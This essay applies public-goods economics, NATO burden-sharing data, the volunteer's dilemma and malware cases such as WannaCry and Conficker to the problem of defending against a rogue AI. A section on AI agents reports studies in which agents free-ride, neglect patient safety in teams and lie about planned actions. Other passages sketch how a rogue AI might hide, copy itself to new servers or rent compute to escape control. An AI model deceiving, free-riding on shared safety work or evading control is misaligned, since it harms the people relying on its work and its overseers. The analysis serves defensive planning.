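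Suppose two countries have stakes of 8 and 2 and would buy 8 and 2 units of defense on their own. In an alliance, the country with more at stake buys all 8 units, as in Varian's model of total-effort goods. Another unit would then be worth only 0.25 to the smaller country, less than it costs, so the smaller country buys none. The larger country pays the full cost and gets 80% of the benefit.

Together the two would do best with 10 units, where one more unit is worth exactly 1 to them combined. They end up a fifth short of that. The size of a group's shortfall depends on how evenly its members share the stakes. In the table, the stakes always add up to 10, and the joint payoff is 10 · ln(G) − G.

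| Stakes | Defense supplied | Best for the group | Joint payoff lost |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| One defender with 10 | 10 | 10 | 0 |
| Two defenders with 8 and 2 | 8 | 10 | 0.2 |
| Two defenders with 5 each | 5 | 10 | 1.9 |
| Ten defenders with 1 each | 1 | 10 | 14.0 |

The amount of defense supplied always equals the largest single stake. Ten equal defenders with the same total stake as the unequal pair buy only an eighth as much defense. Free-riding therefore does less damage when one defender has most of the stake, though it is unfair to the one who pays. For the same reason, Olson and Zeckhauser suggested that NATO's smaller members might form a union, which would have a bigger stake than any of them alone.

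In practice, small allies do pay something. Protection from an ally is like extra income, and a country normally spends part of any extra income on defense. In an all-out war it may spend all of it on defense, and then the burden stops being lopsided, although the alliance still buys less defense than would be best for it. Britain kept up its war effort from 1941 to 1944 even as American strength on its side grew. An open war against a rogue AI might have the same effect, but much of the defensive work comes earlier, when defenders still have other uses for their money.

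A large ally can't easily negotiate a smaller share of the cost. It could threaten to leave small allies undefended, but they would not believe the threat, because their defeat would strengthen the enemy. It also has more to lose than they do if talks fail, and less to gain if talks succeed, since a small country has little to contribute. The United States would have the same difficulty with a country that did nothing about rogue AI, because it could not safely let a rogue AI take over that country's datacenters.

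Allies can solve the problem by splitting the cost of every unit in proportion to their stakes. If the country with a stake of 8 pays 0.8 of each unit, it wants more until 8/G = 0.8, which gives G = 10. The other country pays 0.2 of each unit and wants more until 2/G = 0.2, which also gives G = 10, the best amount for the group.

### Tests on NATO during the Cold War

Olson and Zeckhauser ranked 14 NATO members by the size of their economies in 1964 and by the share of national product they spent on defense. The rankings had a statistically significant correlation of 0.49, where 1 would be a perfect match and 0 no relation. The United States spent 9.0%, Denmark 3.3% and Luxembourg 1.7%. Larger members of the United Nations were also better at paying their assessed contributions.

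Another of their tests is more convincing because it compares two ways of paying within the same alliance. Each member paid for its own forces, but the members split the cost of shared facilities, such as pipelines and supply depots, by negotiated percentages. In 1960 the United States accounted for 74% of the 14 countries' military budgets but only 37% of the cost of the shared facilities. As a share of national income, Norway paid seven times as much toward the facilities as the United States did. The sharing rule may not fully explain the difference, since the facilities were in continental Europe and the host countries eventually owned them.

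A similar contrast exists today. The United States pays about 14.9% of NATO's common funds under a formula based on national income, according to CSIS's *What Does NATO Defense Spending Look Like Heading into the Ankara Summit?* (2026). But it accounts for about 57% of members' total defense spending, according to the latest estimates summarized in *Defence Spending* (2026), from the Estonian research institute ICDS. Governments have accepted the efficient rule for the common funds, which came to only €4.6 billion in 2025, well under 1% of what members spend on defense.

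The link between size and spending held up less well in later studies, which Plümper and Neumayer review in *Free-riding in alliances* (2015). In 1980, Sandler and Forbes found that the correlation had lost statistical significance after 1967 and had fallen to 0.10 by 1975. They also found a correlation of 0.32 for 1960, whereas Olson and Zeckhauser had found 0.64 for the same year using different data, so the original result was probably somewhat fragile. In 1994, Oneal and Diehl controlled for other influences on spending and found that the effect of size shrank by about three-quarters after 1967 but did not disappear.

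Sandler and his coauthors explained the decline with a theory of joint products, in which a defense budget buys several things at once. A missile that deters attacks on every ally is a public good for the alliance, but weapons that protect one country's territory mostly benefit that country. In 1967 NATO replaced its strategy of all-out nuclear retaliation with "flexible response", and small allies could no longer be sure that American missiles would protect them, so they had to buy more protection of their own. Plümper and Neumayer doubt that the type of weapon matters so much. A large ally that can protect itself has less to fear from coming to a small ally's aid, so its protective weapons may help the small ally too. In their view, the extent of free-riding depends on how closely the allies' interests match.

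Plümper and Neumayer also think nearly all earlier tests share a flaw. The United States has military interests worldwide and would spend more of its income on defense than Denmark even if NATO did not exist, so comparing levels of spending can't reveal who free-rides. They looked instead at how spending grew between 1956 and 1988. For each smaller ally, they estimated how strongly its spending responded to growth in American spending, and to growth in Soviet spending in years when Soviet spending grew faster than American spending. They called an ally a free-rider if the two responses added up to less than 1, meaning that it did not keep pace.

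All but one of the smaller allies free-rode, but the smallest did so no more than the rest. Location mattered more than size. With Portugal excluded as an outlier, allies on or near the border of the Soviet bloc free-rode less, as did those whose capitals were closer to Moscow.

The method's inventors acknowledge a weakness in it, which is that a country that contributed very little in 1956 and then kept pace would not count as a free-rider. They conclude that their results flatly contradict the claim that smaller allies free-ride more. That seems right, but the results are weaker evidence against the underlying model, in which contributions depend on what an ally has at stake. Olson and Zeckhauser used the size of an ally's economy to approximate its stake, but noted that a country on the enemy's border might value defense more. Among the European allies, economic size was a poor measure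 of the stake, and distance from Moscow was a better one.

People may also be more loyal to allies than the theory assumes. In laboratory experiments reported in *Brothers in Arms* (2010), alliance members free-rode far less than standard theory predicts, even without meeting or communicating. But their solidarity could fade quickly once the outside enemy was gone.

### What fear and pledges have done since 2014

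After Russia annexed Crimea in 2014, NATO's leaders met in Wales and agreed to aim to spend 2% of GDP on defense, a target nobody could enforce. CSIS counts three members that met it in 2014 and seven in 2022, the year Russia invaded the rest of Ukraine. At The Hague in 2025, the allies set a target of 5% by 2035, with 3.5% for core defense and 1.5% for related items such as protecting infrastructure, though Spain obtained an exemption.

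NATO announced in March 2026 that every ally had reported spending at least 2% of GDP on defense in 2025 (NATO, 2026). Revised figures in July showed that Albania, Slovenia and the Czech Republic had fallen short, according to the Reuters report *Five NATO members seen to spend over 3.5% of GDP* (Bayer, 2026). The table compares that report's 2026 estimates of core defense spending with the 1964 figures from Olson and Zeckhauser.

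| Ally | Share of national product in 1964 | Share of GDP in 2026 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| United States | 9.0% | 3.17% |
| Portugal | 7.7% | 2.1% |
| United Kingdom | 7.0% | 2.56% |
| France | 6.7% | 2.22% |
| Germany (West Germany in 1964) | 5.5% | 2.69% |
| Greece | 4.2% | 3.65% |
| Italy | 4.1% | 2.1% |
| Belgium | 3.7% | 2.0% |
| Poland | not a member | 4.68% |
| Latvia | not a member | 4.92% |
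| Estonia | not a member | 5.1% |
| Lithuania | not a member | 5.33% |

The four largest economies were all among the six highest spenders in 1964, but none of them is in the top five in 2026. Four of those five countries border Russia, and the other, Greece, has long armed itself against Turkey, a fellow member of NATO. Olson and Zeckhauser thought private quarrels like this could make an alliance stronger, because they give small members their own reason to maintain an army.

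The United States still spends more than Canada and the European allies combined, about $850 billion against $634 billion. But their combined share of the total rose from 30.3% in 2021 to 42.7% in 2026, according to ICDS. The National (2026) reports that American spending fell from 3.71% of GDP in 2014 to about 3.2%.

If defense were purely a public good, Lithuania would spend nothing on it, because the United States already provides far more than Lithuania would buy. Lithuania does spend, because its army provides joint products: it defends Lithuania first, and it is also insurance in case the allies don't keep their promise to defend it.

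Krüger and Neugart (2026), in *Contributing to the global public good*, measured how fear of Russia affected allies' military spending. They compared allies that share a land border with Russia or Ukraine to a benchmark constructed from other allies whose economies and military spending had been similar before 2014. By 2022 the border countries were spending about one percentage point of GDP more than the benchmark, according to TU Darmstadt's summary of the study, *Turning point by increasing defense expenditures?*. The remaining allies did not cut their budgets as their neighbors spent more, although under the simple model they would have.

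*Pledge and Forget?* (Becker 2024) compared Denmark and Norway with Finland and Sweden, which felt a similar threat but had not yet joined NATO or made the pledge. Defense spending in the four countries had followed roughly similar paths, but between 2014 and 2020 it grew more in the two members than in the two nonmembers, as CDA Institute's *NATO Responsibility Sharing* also notes. Becker concludes that the pledge raised spending because NATO gives allies public and private ways to influence one another's defense plans. American pressure on members may account for some of the difference, so the comparison doesn't isolate the pledge's effect.

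The 2026 figures are another sign that targets matter. ICDS counts ten allies only slightly above 2%. A shared target of 2% would bring countries in different parts of Europe to almost the same number, which fear alone would hardly do.

Fear seems to have raised total spending more than the 2% target did. CSIS estimates that Canada and the European allies increased their defense spending by 33% after inflation between 2014 and 2022, or about 3.6% a year. Over the next three years, their spending rose by 54%, or about 15% a year. The target was in place for almost all of that time, so it can't explain the acceleration. Russia's invasion of Ukraine probably explains most of it, and American pressure some of the rest. A pledge made before any disaster can apparently get reluctant members to a modest minimum, but the countries that went far beyond it were mostly the ones that felt directly threatened.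 Defenders against rogue AI would have only pledges to rely on while the danger seemed remote.

### Would one defender pay for AI defense alone?

AI computing power is even more concentrated than NATO's military spending. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks the industry, estimates in *Geopolitics of AI* that 72% of the computing power added since 2022 is in the United States and about 10% is in China. Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle together owned 71% of the world's total at the end of 2025, up from 63% in early 2024. Epoch AI estimates that Google alone holds about a quarter.

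Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026) explains that OpenAI and Anthropic rent nearly all of their computing power, mostly from the large cloud companies. The companies that best understand the most advanced AI systems are therefore often not the ones that can switch off the machines those systems run on.

A defender's computing power determines what it can do, but its willingness to pay depends on how much it stands to lose. Based on the NATO figures, the United States produces about $27 trillion a year. Suppose that a takeover by a rogue AI would cost it only one year's output. A $1 billion detection program would then be worth buying if it reduced the chance of a takeover by at least one in 27,000. A company worth $1 trillion, which can lose no more than that, would need a reduction of at least one in 1,000. So a program that reduced the chance by one in 10,000 would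 be worth buying for the US government but not for the company.

On these numbers, the United States should be willing to pay by itself for several of the tasks that need only one capable provider or one sufficient budget. These include inventing a general method of detection, checking whether an alarm is real and keeping a response team on standby. If China's stake is about as large, the model doesn't determine which of the two would pay. The calculation also assumes that a government notices the danger in time, and the large companies that neglected OpenSSL before Heartbleed also had enough at stake to justify paying.

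Joint products should reduce free-riding, because they give defenders a private benefit from spending on shared defense. A cloud company that can find a rogue AI on its own servers also protects its customers and revenue, so it would buy some detection out of self-interest. The United States and China each have reason to build cyberdefenses against the other, and some of these would work against a rogue AI. Olson and Zeckhauser expected mistrust to increase an alliance's forces in this way, but they also expected it to make coordination worse. The United States and China might therefore both have excellent defenses and still fail to warn each other about a rogue AI.

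### When the strong have to pay for the weak

Wealth helps less with a weakest-link task such as denying computing power to a rogue AI. American export controls are a partial test, because they require sellers and middlemen in many countries to keep advanced chips away from a determined buyer. Epoch AI estimates that smugglers had brought the equivalent of 660,000 Nvidia H100 AI chips into China by the end of 2025, though the true number could be anywhere from 290,000 to 1.6 million. It estimates that SpaceXAI, a leading American developer, was using the equivalent of 615,000 at that time. A rogue AI would not need to smuggle chips if it could rent them where they already were, and it might need far fewer.

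The defenders would not have a full list of the providers that have to refuse. Epoch AI's *AI Chip Owners* attributes a significant minority of the world's AI computing power to "other" customers outside the main groups of companies.

A strong defender can still improve the defense by paying for weak defenders' extra effort. If the level of defense, X, is the smaller of the two contributions in the earlier example with stakes of 8 and 2, the weak defender stops at 2, and anything the strong one contributes beyond 2 is wasted. If the strong defender also pays for the weak one's effort beyond 2, each further unit of defense costs it 2, and it continues until its marginal benefit, 8/X, equals 2, at X = 4. It spends 6 in all, 4 on its own effort and 2 on the weak defender's. Its payoff rises from 3.5 to 5.1, and the weak defender gains as well.

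The number of weak links limits this. With three weak defenders instead of one, each further unit would cost the strong defender 4. At X = 2 another unit is worth only 4 to it, so it gains nothing by starting. If the weak defenders are all alike, the strong one will pay only if the ratio of its stake to one weak defender's stake is greater than the total number of defenders. The US government's stake may be thousands of times that of a small cloud company, so it could afford to help a great many such companies, far more than a large cloud company could.

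Weak defenders may also hold out for more help. If the weak defender in the first example contributed nothing, the strong one would have to cover both of them, spending 8 to reach the same level of 4. Its payoff would be 3.1, worse than the 3.5 it had before it offered any help. It would still do this because the alternative is no defense at all.

Smallpox eradication is the best-known case in which rich countries helped pay to protect poorer ones. Rich countries had mostly eliminated the disease at home by the 1960s, but they had to keep vaccinating people as long as travelers could bring it back. Foreign donors paid about a third of the campaign's cost. The United States was the largest donor, and by Barrett's figures it earns back about 14 times what it spent every year. The last natural case occurred in Somalia in 1977.

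The countries where smallpox was still spreading paid the other two-thirds rather than free-riding. They had good reason to pay, since their own people were dying. Superpower rivalry did not prevent the campaign, which the Soviet Union had proposed in 1958 and supported with large donations of vaccine.

Denying computing power to a rogue AI would be harder than eradicating smallpox. Smallpox infected only humans and caused a visible rash, so health workers could find the remaining cases, whereas a rogue AI would hide and could choose the provider least likely to notice it. Eradication also ended the need to spend money fighting smallpox, but cloud companies would have to keep screening customers for as long as anyone could build a dangerous AI. Countries with smallpox wanted to get rid of it, while a careless cloud company earns money from a rogue AI that pays its bills. If the United States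 paid careless companies to improve, other companies would have a reason to be careless until it paid them too.

The United States or a large cloud company could afford to build a screening service and give it free to every provider, which would avoid rewarding the careless ones. But the service would have to inspect customers and what they run, so a Chinese provider would have good reason to refuse one from the US government.

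## Waiting for someone else to act

Some defensive tasks need only one defender. A single lab could check whether an alarm is real, and whoever learns of a rogue AI first could warn everyone else. But if several defenders could do the job, each has a reason to leave it to another, and the rogue AI keeps running while they wait.

### The volunteer's dilemma

The sociologist Andreas Diekmann modeled this problem in 1985 as a game he called the volunteer's dilemma. Each of N players decides whether to act, without knowing what the others will do. If at least one acts, every player gets a benefit b. Acting reduces a player's own payoff by c, which is smaller than b, so a lone player would always act.

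With two or more players, it is an equilibrium for exactly one of them to act while the rest do nothing. But there are N equilibria of this kind, one for each player, and nothing in the game selects one of them, which is the case for naming a responder in advance. If the players are all alike and can't agree on who should go, the usual prediction is that each acts with the same probability p. A player will leave the decision to chance only if acting and holding back pay equally well. Acting pays b − c for certain, and holding back pays b if at least one of the other N − 1 players acts. So

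b − c = b · (1 − (1 − p)^(N−1))

which simplifies to (1 − p)^(N−1) = c/b. The left side is the chance that all the other players hold back. The chance that nobody acts at all is therefore

(1 − p)^N = (c/b)^(N/(N−1))

The table shows what this means if acting costs a fifth of what it is worth to each defender.

| Defenders | Chance that a given defender acts | Chance that nobody acts |
| --- | --- | --- |
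| 1 | 100% | 0% |
| 2 | 80% | 4% |
| 3 | 55% | 9% |
| 5 | 33% | 13% |
| 10 | 16% | 17% |
| 100 | 1.6% | 20% |

For any one defender, the chance that all the others hold back is 20%, however many there are. A defender in a pair acts 80% of the time, so it usually steps in when the other holds back, but a defender in a group of a hundred almost never does.

Adding defenders makes it more likely that nobody acts, but the probability never exceeds c/b, the ratio of the cost of acting to its benefit. If that ratio were one in a thousand, ten defenders would all hold back about once in 2,000 times. An extinction threat doesn't guarantee such a low ratio, though, since a single warning may reduce the risk only slightly.

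### How people behave in experiments

In *Yes, I'll do it* (Kopányi-Peuker, 2018), 648 people in Amsterdam and Valencia played the game once for real money. Everyone in a group earned €10 if at least one member volunteered, and volunteering cost €5 or €8.

| Group size | Volunteered at €5 | Theory | Volunteered at €8 | Theory |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 3 | 31% | 29% | 20% | 11% |
| 15 | 20% | 5% | 11% | 2% |
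| 39 | 23% | 2% | 23% | less than 1% |
| About 100 | 21% | less than 1% | 18% | less than 1% |

The theory predicted behavior well for groups of three when volunteering cost €5, and badly in almost every other case. People in large groups volunteered far more often than it predicts, so all 16 groups of 15 or more had at least one volunteer. For a group of 15, the theory predicts a 52% chance of at least one volunteer at €5 and a 21% chance at €8. The groups without a volunteer were all groups of three, of which only 67% had one at €5 and 41% at €8.

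There was only one group of each of the two largest sizes at each cost, but other experiments had similar results. In *An experimental examination of the volunteer's dilemma*, Goeree, Holt and Smith (2017) had groups of 2 to 12 people play 20 rounds. Individuals volunteered less often in larger groups, as the theory predicts, but larger groups were more likely to contain a volunteer, contrary to the theory. *Fact-Finding in Social Networks* (2025) reports that experiments confirm the prediction about individuals but typically not the one about groups.

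Some people seem to want to be the one who helps. Bergstrom, Garratt and Leo (2017), in *Let Me, or Let George?*, gave $10 to all but one member of each group, and any of them could give up $1 or $4 to help the member who got nothing. Only the first volunteer had to pay. Between 15% and 36% of participants volunteered at the first possible instant, although they could have waited for someone else to do it. The share was highest when helping cost $1 and the experimenters announced who had paid. Between 17% and 42% would not help even when nobody else could.

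If 15% of people are this eager, a group of 20 has a 96% chance of including at least one of them, but a group of three has only a 39% chance. That would explain why small groups do worse. Bergstrom and colleagues conclude that eager volunteers are enough to overcome free-riding unless the task needs many people.

The best-known evidence that crowds stand by comes from psychology. In an experiment that John Darley and Bibb Latané published in 1968, one member of a group of two, three or six people faked a seizure. The more bystanders there were, the less likely a participant was to report it. They found the same effect in another experiment that year, in which doing nothing put the participants themselves in danger, which is closer to the position of defenders.

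But each group in the seizure experiment had only one real participant, and the others were assistants. As Kopányi-Peuker points out, the experiment could not measure how often a whole group would fail to get help. Suppose that a lone witness calls for help 80% of the time, and each of five witnesses calls only 30% of the time. The chance that at least one of the five calls is 1 − 0.7⁵, or 83%, so the victim is no worse off with five witnesses than with one. The research was also inspired by reports that almost 40 neighbors had watched the murder of Kitty Genovese in 1964 and that none of them had called the police. In 2007 Manning and colleagues found no evidence that there had been so many inactive witnesses.

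This is fairly good news for tasks that many defenders could perform, such as raising an alarm about something anyone can see. It is less reassuring for tasks that only a few labs or agencies could perform, because those cases resemble the groups of three. Companies may also have fewer eager volunteers than these experiments suggest. An employee who wants to act usually needs approval from managers and lawyers, whose job is to ask what it would cost the company.

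### What delay costs

Diekmann's players get one chance to act, but defenders who don't act today can usually act tomorrow, so reluctance to volunteer may show up as delay. *Dragon-slaying and ballroom dancing* (Bliss and Nalebuff, 1984) studies the private supply of a public good as a waiting game of this kind. In a simple version, N identical defenders each lose d for every day the rogue AI keeps running, and whoever stops it loses C.

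Suppose each defender acts at a rate of r per day, meaning that over any short period its chance of acting is r times the length of the period. A defender that waits a little longer loses d per day. In return, there is a chance of (N − 1)r per day that another defender acts and saves it C. Waiting and acting are equally attractive when

(N − 1) · r · C = d

Together, the N defenders act at rate N · r, so the average delay before one of them acts is 1/(N · r), which equals (N − 1)C/(Nd).

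If acting is as bad for a defender as 30 days of harm from the rogue AI, a lone defender acts at once, two defenders wait an average of 15 days before one of them acts, and ten wait an average of 27. With ten defenders, there is an 11% chance that the rogue AI is still running after 60 days.

Over 27 days of waiting, ten defenders lose 270d between them, nine times the cost of stopping the rogue AI. With that cost added, they lose as much as if all ten had paid to act on the first day.

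Experiments with a time limit give mixed support to this pessimistic view. Kopányi-Peuker reviews one by Otsubo and Rapoport in which people in groups of nine volunteered earlier than theory predicts. In another, Babcock and colleagues gave three-person groups two minutes in which any one member could make an investment that would benefit all three. Someone invested in about 84% of the groups, and in roughly two-thirds of those, the investment came at the last moment.

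As a rogue AI grows, each day of waiting does more harm, and the AI becomes harder to stop, which raises C. If C grows at a rate g, a defender that waits must also count the increase in its own C, and the condition becomes (N − 1) · r · C = d + gC. The table gives the average delay for ten defenders when C starts at 30 times d.

| What doubles every ten days | Average delay |
| --- | --- |
| Nothing | 27 days |
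| The daily harm | 13 days |
| The cost of acting | 10 days |
| Both | 9 days |

The delay shrinks even if only the cost of acting grows, because defenders who expect the cost to rise have a reason to act sooner. But they still don't act soon enough to avoid the increase. When both quantities double every ten days, the defender that finally acts bears about two and a half times the original cost on average.

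These delays are shorter only if defenders notice the growth, which a rogue AI would have good reason to hide. If it does little visible harm while it copies itself to new servers, defenders will see no need to hurry, even though stopping it gets harder every day.

The model also assumes that defenders will eventually act at any price. But a company won't spend more to stop a rogue AI than it stands to lose, so after a certain point it will give up. Just before that point, the defenders have one last chance to act, which puts them back in Diekmann's game. If the rogue AI has spread by then, a single volunteer may no longer be enough.

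### Whether AI defenders would wait too

AI systems would do much of the defensive work and could act faster than any committee, but several recent experiments have found that AI agents also leave it to each other to act.

*Aligning AI Teams* (Srinivasan, Matthews and colleagues, 2026) compared single AI agents with teams of nine, made up of a project manager and eight coders that all ran on the same model. One task was to write a program that decides which hospital patients to treat for sepsis, which was fatal in the scenario if missed. The agents were told to catch at least 95% of cases and keep the average cost under $1,000 per patient. Doing both was impossible, so they had to choose how much safety to give up.

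With Claude Mythos Preview, the most capable model in the study, the share of sepsis cases caught was 59 percentage points lower for programs written by teams than for those written by single agents. The gap was about 35 points for two other models and 5 points or less for the remaining two. But more capable models did not do consistently worse. On a second task, recommending news articles without spreading misinformation, Mythos Preview had the smallest gap of the five models, at 3 points.

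Srinivasan's group attributes the gap largely to diffusion of responsibility. Agents in teams were less likely to test the finished program, and when they noticed it would harm patients, they were less likely to try to fix it. These behaviors statistically accounted for 84% of the gap on the sepsis task but much less on the news task, where the link was consistent for only one model.

Across models, teams caught 26 percentage points more sepsis cases when one coder was the safety lead, with authority to change anyone's code, which was enough to match a single agent. The gain rose to 32 points when the manager also wrote a document setting out the safety goals for the whole system. Telling every coder that it was personally responsible for safety did not close the gap with a single agent, and neither did having the coders review each other's work. The study tested only Claude models.

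Each agent in these teams had a narrow assignment and mostly kept to it, which is usually what people want from an AI agent. This was not free-riding in the economist's sense, since the agents had nothing to gain by holding back. Keeping to narrow assignments could still hurt a defense against rogue AI, because an agent guarding a bank's servers might see signs of a rogue AI on someone else's servers and treat those signs as outside its job.

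Defenders mostly work for different owners, and *Worse Together* (Paliskara, Namchittai and Lampinen, 2026) studies agents in that position. In one setting, each researcher on a team had an agent, and the agents had to share a computing budget too small for all their jobs. As teams grew from 4 to 16 researchers, the share of agents that ever did anything fell from 66% to 10% for Claude Sonnet 5 and from 82% to 25% for GPT-5.6-sol. The number of active agents fell from between two and three to between one and two for Sonnet, but rose slightly for GPT-5.6-sol, from about three to four. So larger teams did not always have fewer volunteers, much as in the experiments with people.

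Another setting was a fully booked clinic, where each urgent patient's agent had to move a routine appointment to make room. In the harder version, the facts showing that a patient was urgent arrived over several calls. Teams of Claude Opus 5 agents succeeded 70% of the time, compared with 85% for a single agent that handled every caller. In 80% of the cases these teams missed, at least one agent had all the facts by the end, but the patient still did not get an appointment in time. Clear instructions, including a rule against offering urgent patients anything other than a same-day visit, raised the teams' success rate across both versions from 71% to 95%.

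A team lead improved results in the computing setting at every team size. It made almost no difference when agents placed a shared food order or booked a trip, because agents there usually failed by checking out before reading their messages. Paliskara and colleagues also warn that systems that arise on their own can't be counted on to have a lead. Defenders spread over many companies and countries fit that description fairly well.

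None of this shows whether AI agents free-ride when doing so benefits them. *Corrupted by Reasoning* (Guzman Piedrahita, Yang and colleagues, 2025) tested that more directly with a public-goods game. Seven copies of a model each received 20 tokens a round for 15 rounds and chose how many to put into a common pool. The game multiplied the pool by 1.6 and split it equally, so each agent did best by keeping its tokens, though all would gain if everyone contributed. Agents could also choose to join a group whose members could reward or punish each other.

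| Model | Average contribution | Share of decisions to give 5 tokens or fewer |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Llama-3.3-70B | 18.7 | 0% |
| GPT-4o-mini | 14.9 | 0% |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 14.3 | 0% |
| GPT-4o | 13.7 | 0% |
| o3-mini, high reasoning | 12.6 | 30% |
| o3-mini, medium reasoning | 11.1 | 0% |
| o3-mini, low reasoning | 9.3 | 7% |
| o1-preview | 9.2 | 51% |
| o1-mini | 5.4 | 69% |

The last five models in the table are reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before answering, and they all contributed less than the other four. An o1-mini agent justified giving nothing by saying this would "maximize my own payoff". But o3-mini's average contribution rose with its reasoning setting, so more reasoning did not always mean less cooperation. Two of the reasoning results come from a single run each, and all the models date from early 2025 or before, so the ranking is weak evidence about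 today's systems.

Newer studies show large differences between models. In *Moral Hazard in Multi-Agent Language Models* (2026), one model still looked up the information its group needed 96% of the time in groups of ten, while Muse Spark 1.1 obtained and passed on less as its groups grew. Even the first model's groups got all ten answers right only 69% of the time, about what ten independent agents with 96% accuracy would achieve. *Cheap Talk, Empty Promise* (2026) had nine models announce their plans before playing several games. In the volunteer's dilemma, their rate of lying stayed between 35% and 41% whether the group had three members or ten. An AI defender's announcement that it will act may therefore be weak evidence that it will.

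A model that contributes in a game may also be doing so out of habit. *Cooperation Without Adaptation* (2026) cites research in which models contributed the same amount to a public good even when the good returned nothing. It also cites a more hopeful finding that people who delegated to artificial agents in a game about a shared risk succeeded more often. For real defenders, the underlying model's habits probably matter less than the instructions it is given. A company that tells its AI systems to protect the company's interests will give them its own reasons to wait for others to act.

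### When volunteers did act

WannaCry, a program that encrypted people's files and demanded a ransom, spread around the world on May 12, 2017, and hit hospitals across Britain. Marcus Hutchins, a security researcher who wrote under the name MalwareTech, was supposed to be on vacation. In *How to Accidentally Stop a Global Cyber Attacks* (2017), he describes getting a copy that afternoon. The program tried to contact a web address that nobody owned, so he registered it. WannaCry shut itself down whenever the address responded, and the attack stalled within hours of starting. The address cost $10.69, according to a Guardian report quoted by BGR.

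Hutchins had his own reason to act, so this was hardly a volunteer's dilemma. His job was to track malicious software, and he had registered several thousand such addresses in the previous year to see which computers were infected. He learned only later that he had stopped the attack. Virus Bulletin's *The WannaCry kill switch wasn't inserted to make someone a hero* (2017) argues that the practice was so common that someone was bound to register the address. Three days after Hutchins did so, Check Point Research's *WannaCry* (2017) announced that the company had done the same for a new version. When an action is cheap, routine and also benefits whoever takes it, someone will usually take it soon. A rogue AI probably won't have such a convenient off switch, and Hutchins warned at the time that even WannaCry's creators could remove theirs and try again.

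Stopping the Conficker worm took far more work. The worm began infecting Windows computers in November 2008 and soon controlled millions of them. Each day the infected machines used a formula to generate 250 web addresses, then checked those addresses for new instructions. Researchers worked out the formula, so they could register the addresses before the worm's author did. The security company FireEye had recently tried this against Srizbi, another network of infected computers. FireEye kept the criminals out for about two weeks, but they regained control when it could not afford to continue.

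At first a few researchers registered the Conficker worm's addresses by hand and paid the fees themselves. Large-scale coordination began only at the end of January 2009, about ten weeks after the worm appeared, by which time it had infected more than a million computers. The Rendon Group's *Conficker Working Group* (2011), a review commissioned by the US Department of Homeland Security, describes how Microsoft, security firms, academics and the companies that manage web addresses then formed an unofficial group. ICANN, which coordinates the world's internet addresses, waived its fees, and the Chinese authorities agreed to block addresses ending in .cn.

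The author responded with a version that generated 50,000 addresses a day under the domains of more than 100 countries. The group had less than three weeks to prepare, but most of the countries' registries cooperated, and the group blocked every address on the first day. But in March it missed two or three addresses, and the author used the opening to upgrade more machines. The new version could also pass updates directly from one infected computer to another, which blocking addresses could not prevent.

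Nearly all the members interviewed thought they had kept the author from controlling most of the infected machines. They judged their efforts to clean those machines much more harshly, and one called the cleanup an "absolute failure". At least five million machines remained infected, and nobody had identified the author. The review relies on interviews with 15 members, who also commented on the draft, so it may overstate the successes. According to the review, the author also did not seem to have tried very hard. Some members believed a determined author would have found a gap in their defenses, and a rogue AI fighting for its survival would presumably be determined.

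Blocking addresses was a weakest-link task, since missing even one could make the effort fail, but a limited number of organizations controlled the addresses, and ICANN could help reach those organizations. Cleaning up the computers required action by millions of owners, many of whom had not installed a free update. One member pointed out that companies could make money by cleaning up particular internet providers' networks, but that nobody would pay to clean up the internet as a whole. Businesses had much the same attitude to paying for the upkeep of OpenSSL.

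The Rendon Group lists several reasons that members volunteered, including altruism, publicity, professional contacts, the chance to make money from the data, and worry about being left out. The private benefits help explain why so many people joined, but they did less to keep them involved. Many members had full-time jobs and worked on Conficker at night and on weekends, and several named burnout as a main weakness. Members' most common advice to their earlier selves was to prepare for a longer fight. Some of the country registries, a few of which complained about the staff time involved, eventually said they would stop blocking addresses for the version that generated 50,000 a day, though that version alone was still on hundreds of thousands of computers.

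## Reporting early: lessons from pandemics and AI incidents

Researchers in many countries could see the Conficker worm, so any of them could raise the alarm. A rogue AI may at first be visible to only one party, such as the developer whose system escaped or the company it broke into. If that party keeps the problem to itself, nobody else can raise the alarm at that stage.

### The incentive to keep quiet

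An early warning helps everyone who might be hit next, while most of the cost falls on whoever gives it. A country that reports an outbreak may lose tourists and exports. A company that reports a rogue AI may lose customers, face lawsuits and invite new regulation.

Suppose that reporting costs a company C in blame and lost business, and that it gets b in return, mostly as help with containing the problem. If it keeps quiet, the story comes out anyway with probability q, and the company then loses C plus a further penalty F for having hidden it. It expects to lose C − b by reporting and q(C + F) by keeping quiet, so it reports if

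C − b ≤ q(C + F)

This condition does not include the benefit to everyone else, so the company would make the same choice even if that benefit were a thousand times C.

The table starts from a case where C is 100, b is 10 and F is 50, and changes one number at a time.

| Case | Chance of exposure needed before the company reports |
| --- | --- |
| Starting case | 60% |
| Penalty for hiding raised from 50 to 200 | 30% |
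| Cost of blame and lost business halved | 40% |
| Reporter's own benefit raised from 10 to 40 | 40% |

Each row corresponds to a familiar policy. Fines raise F, and legal protection for those who report lowers C. Giving them help or money raises b, as when pandemic bonds pay a poor country once an outbreak meets preset conditions. Governments can also raise q by looking for outbreaks and AI incidents themselves.

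Companies are least willing to report the earliest signs of a problem, because these are often false alarms. Suppose the company in the starting case thinks there is an even chance that its problem is real, and that customers will react before anyone has checked. If it reports, it loses 95 on average, because it loses 100 whether or not the problem is real and has only an even chance of needing the help that would offset part of that loss. If it keeps quiet, it loses at most 75 on average, even if a real problem is certain to come out. So the company waits for confirmation instead of giving an early warning.

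### Three outbreaks

The first known patient with SARS, a severe respiratory disease caused by a new coronavirus, fell ill in China's Guangdong province in mid-November 2002. China told the World Health Organization (WHO) about the outbreak almost three months later, on February 11, 2003, and only after the WHO had asked about rumors. Ten days later, an infected doctor from Guangdong checked in to a Hong Kong hotel, and other guests carried the virus to Vietnam, Singapore and Canada. Officials in Beijing kept understating the city's cases until April, when a military surgeon, Jiang Yanyong, contradicted them in the press. The government then dismissed the health minister and the mayor of Beijing and raised the city's count from 37 to 339. SARS infected about 8,100 people worldwide and killed 774.

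In the model's terms, the officials acted as if q were low, and they were wrong. Chinese rules at the time made an outbreak a state secret until the health ministry announced it, which kept doctors in one province from warning doctors in the next. But China broke no international rule by staying silent, because the health regulations then in force required countries to report only cholera, plague and yellow fever.

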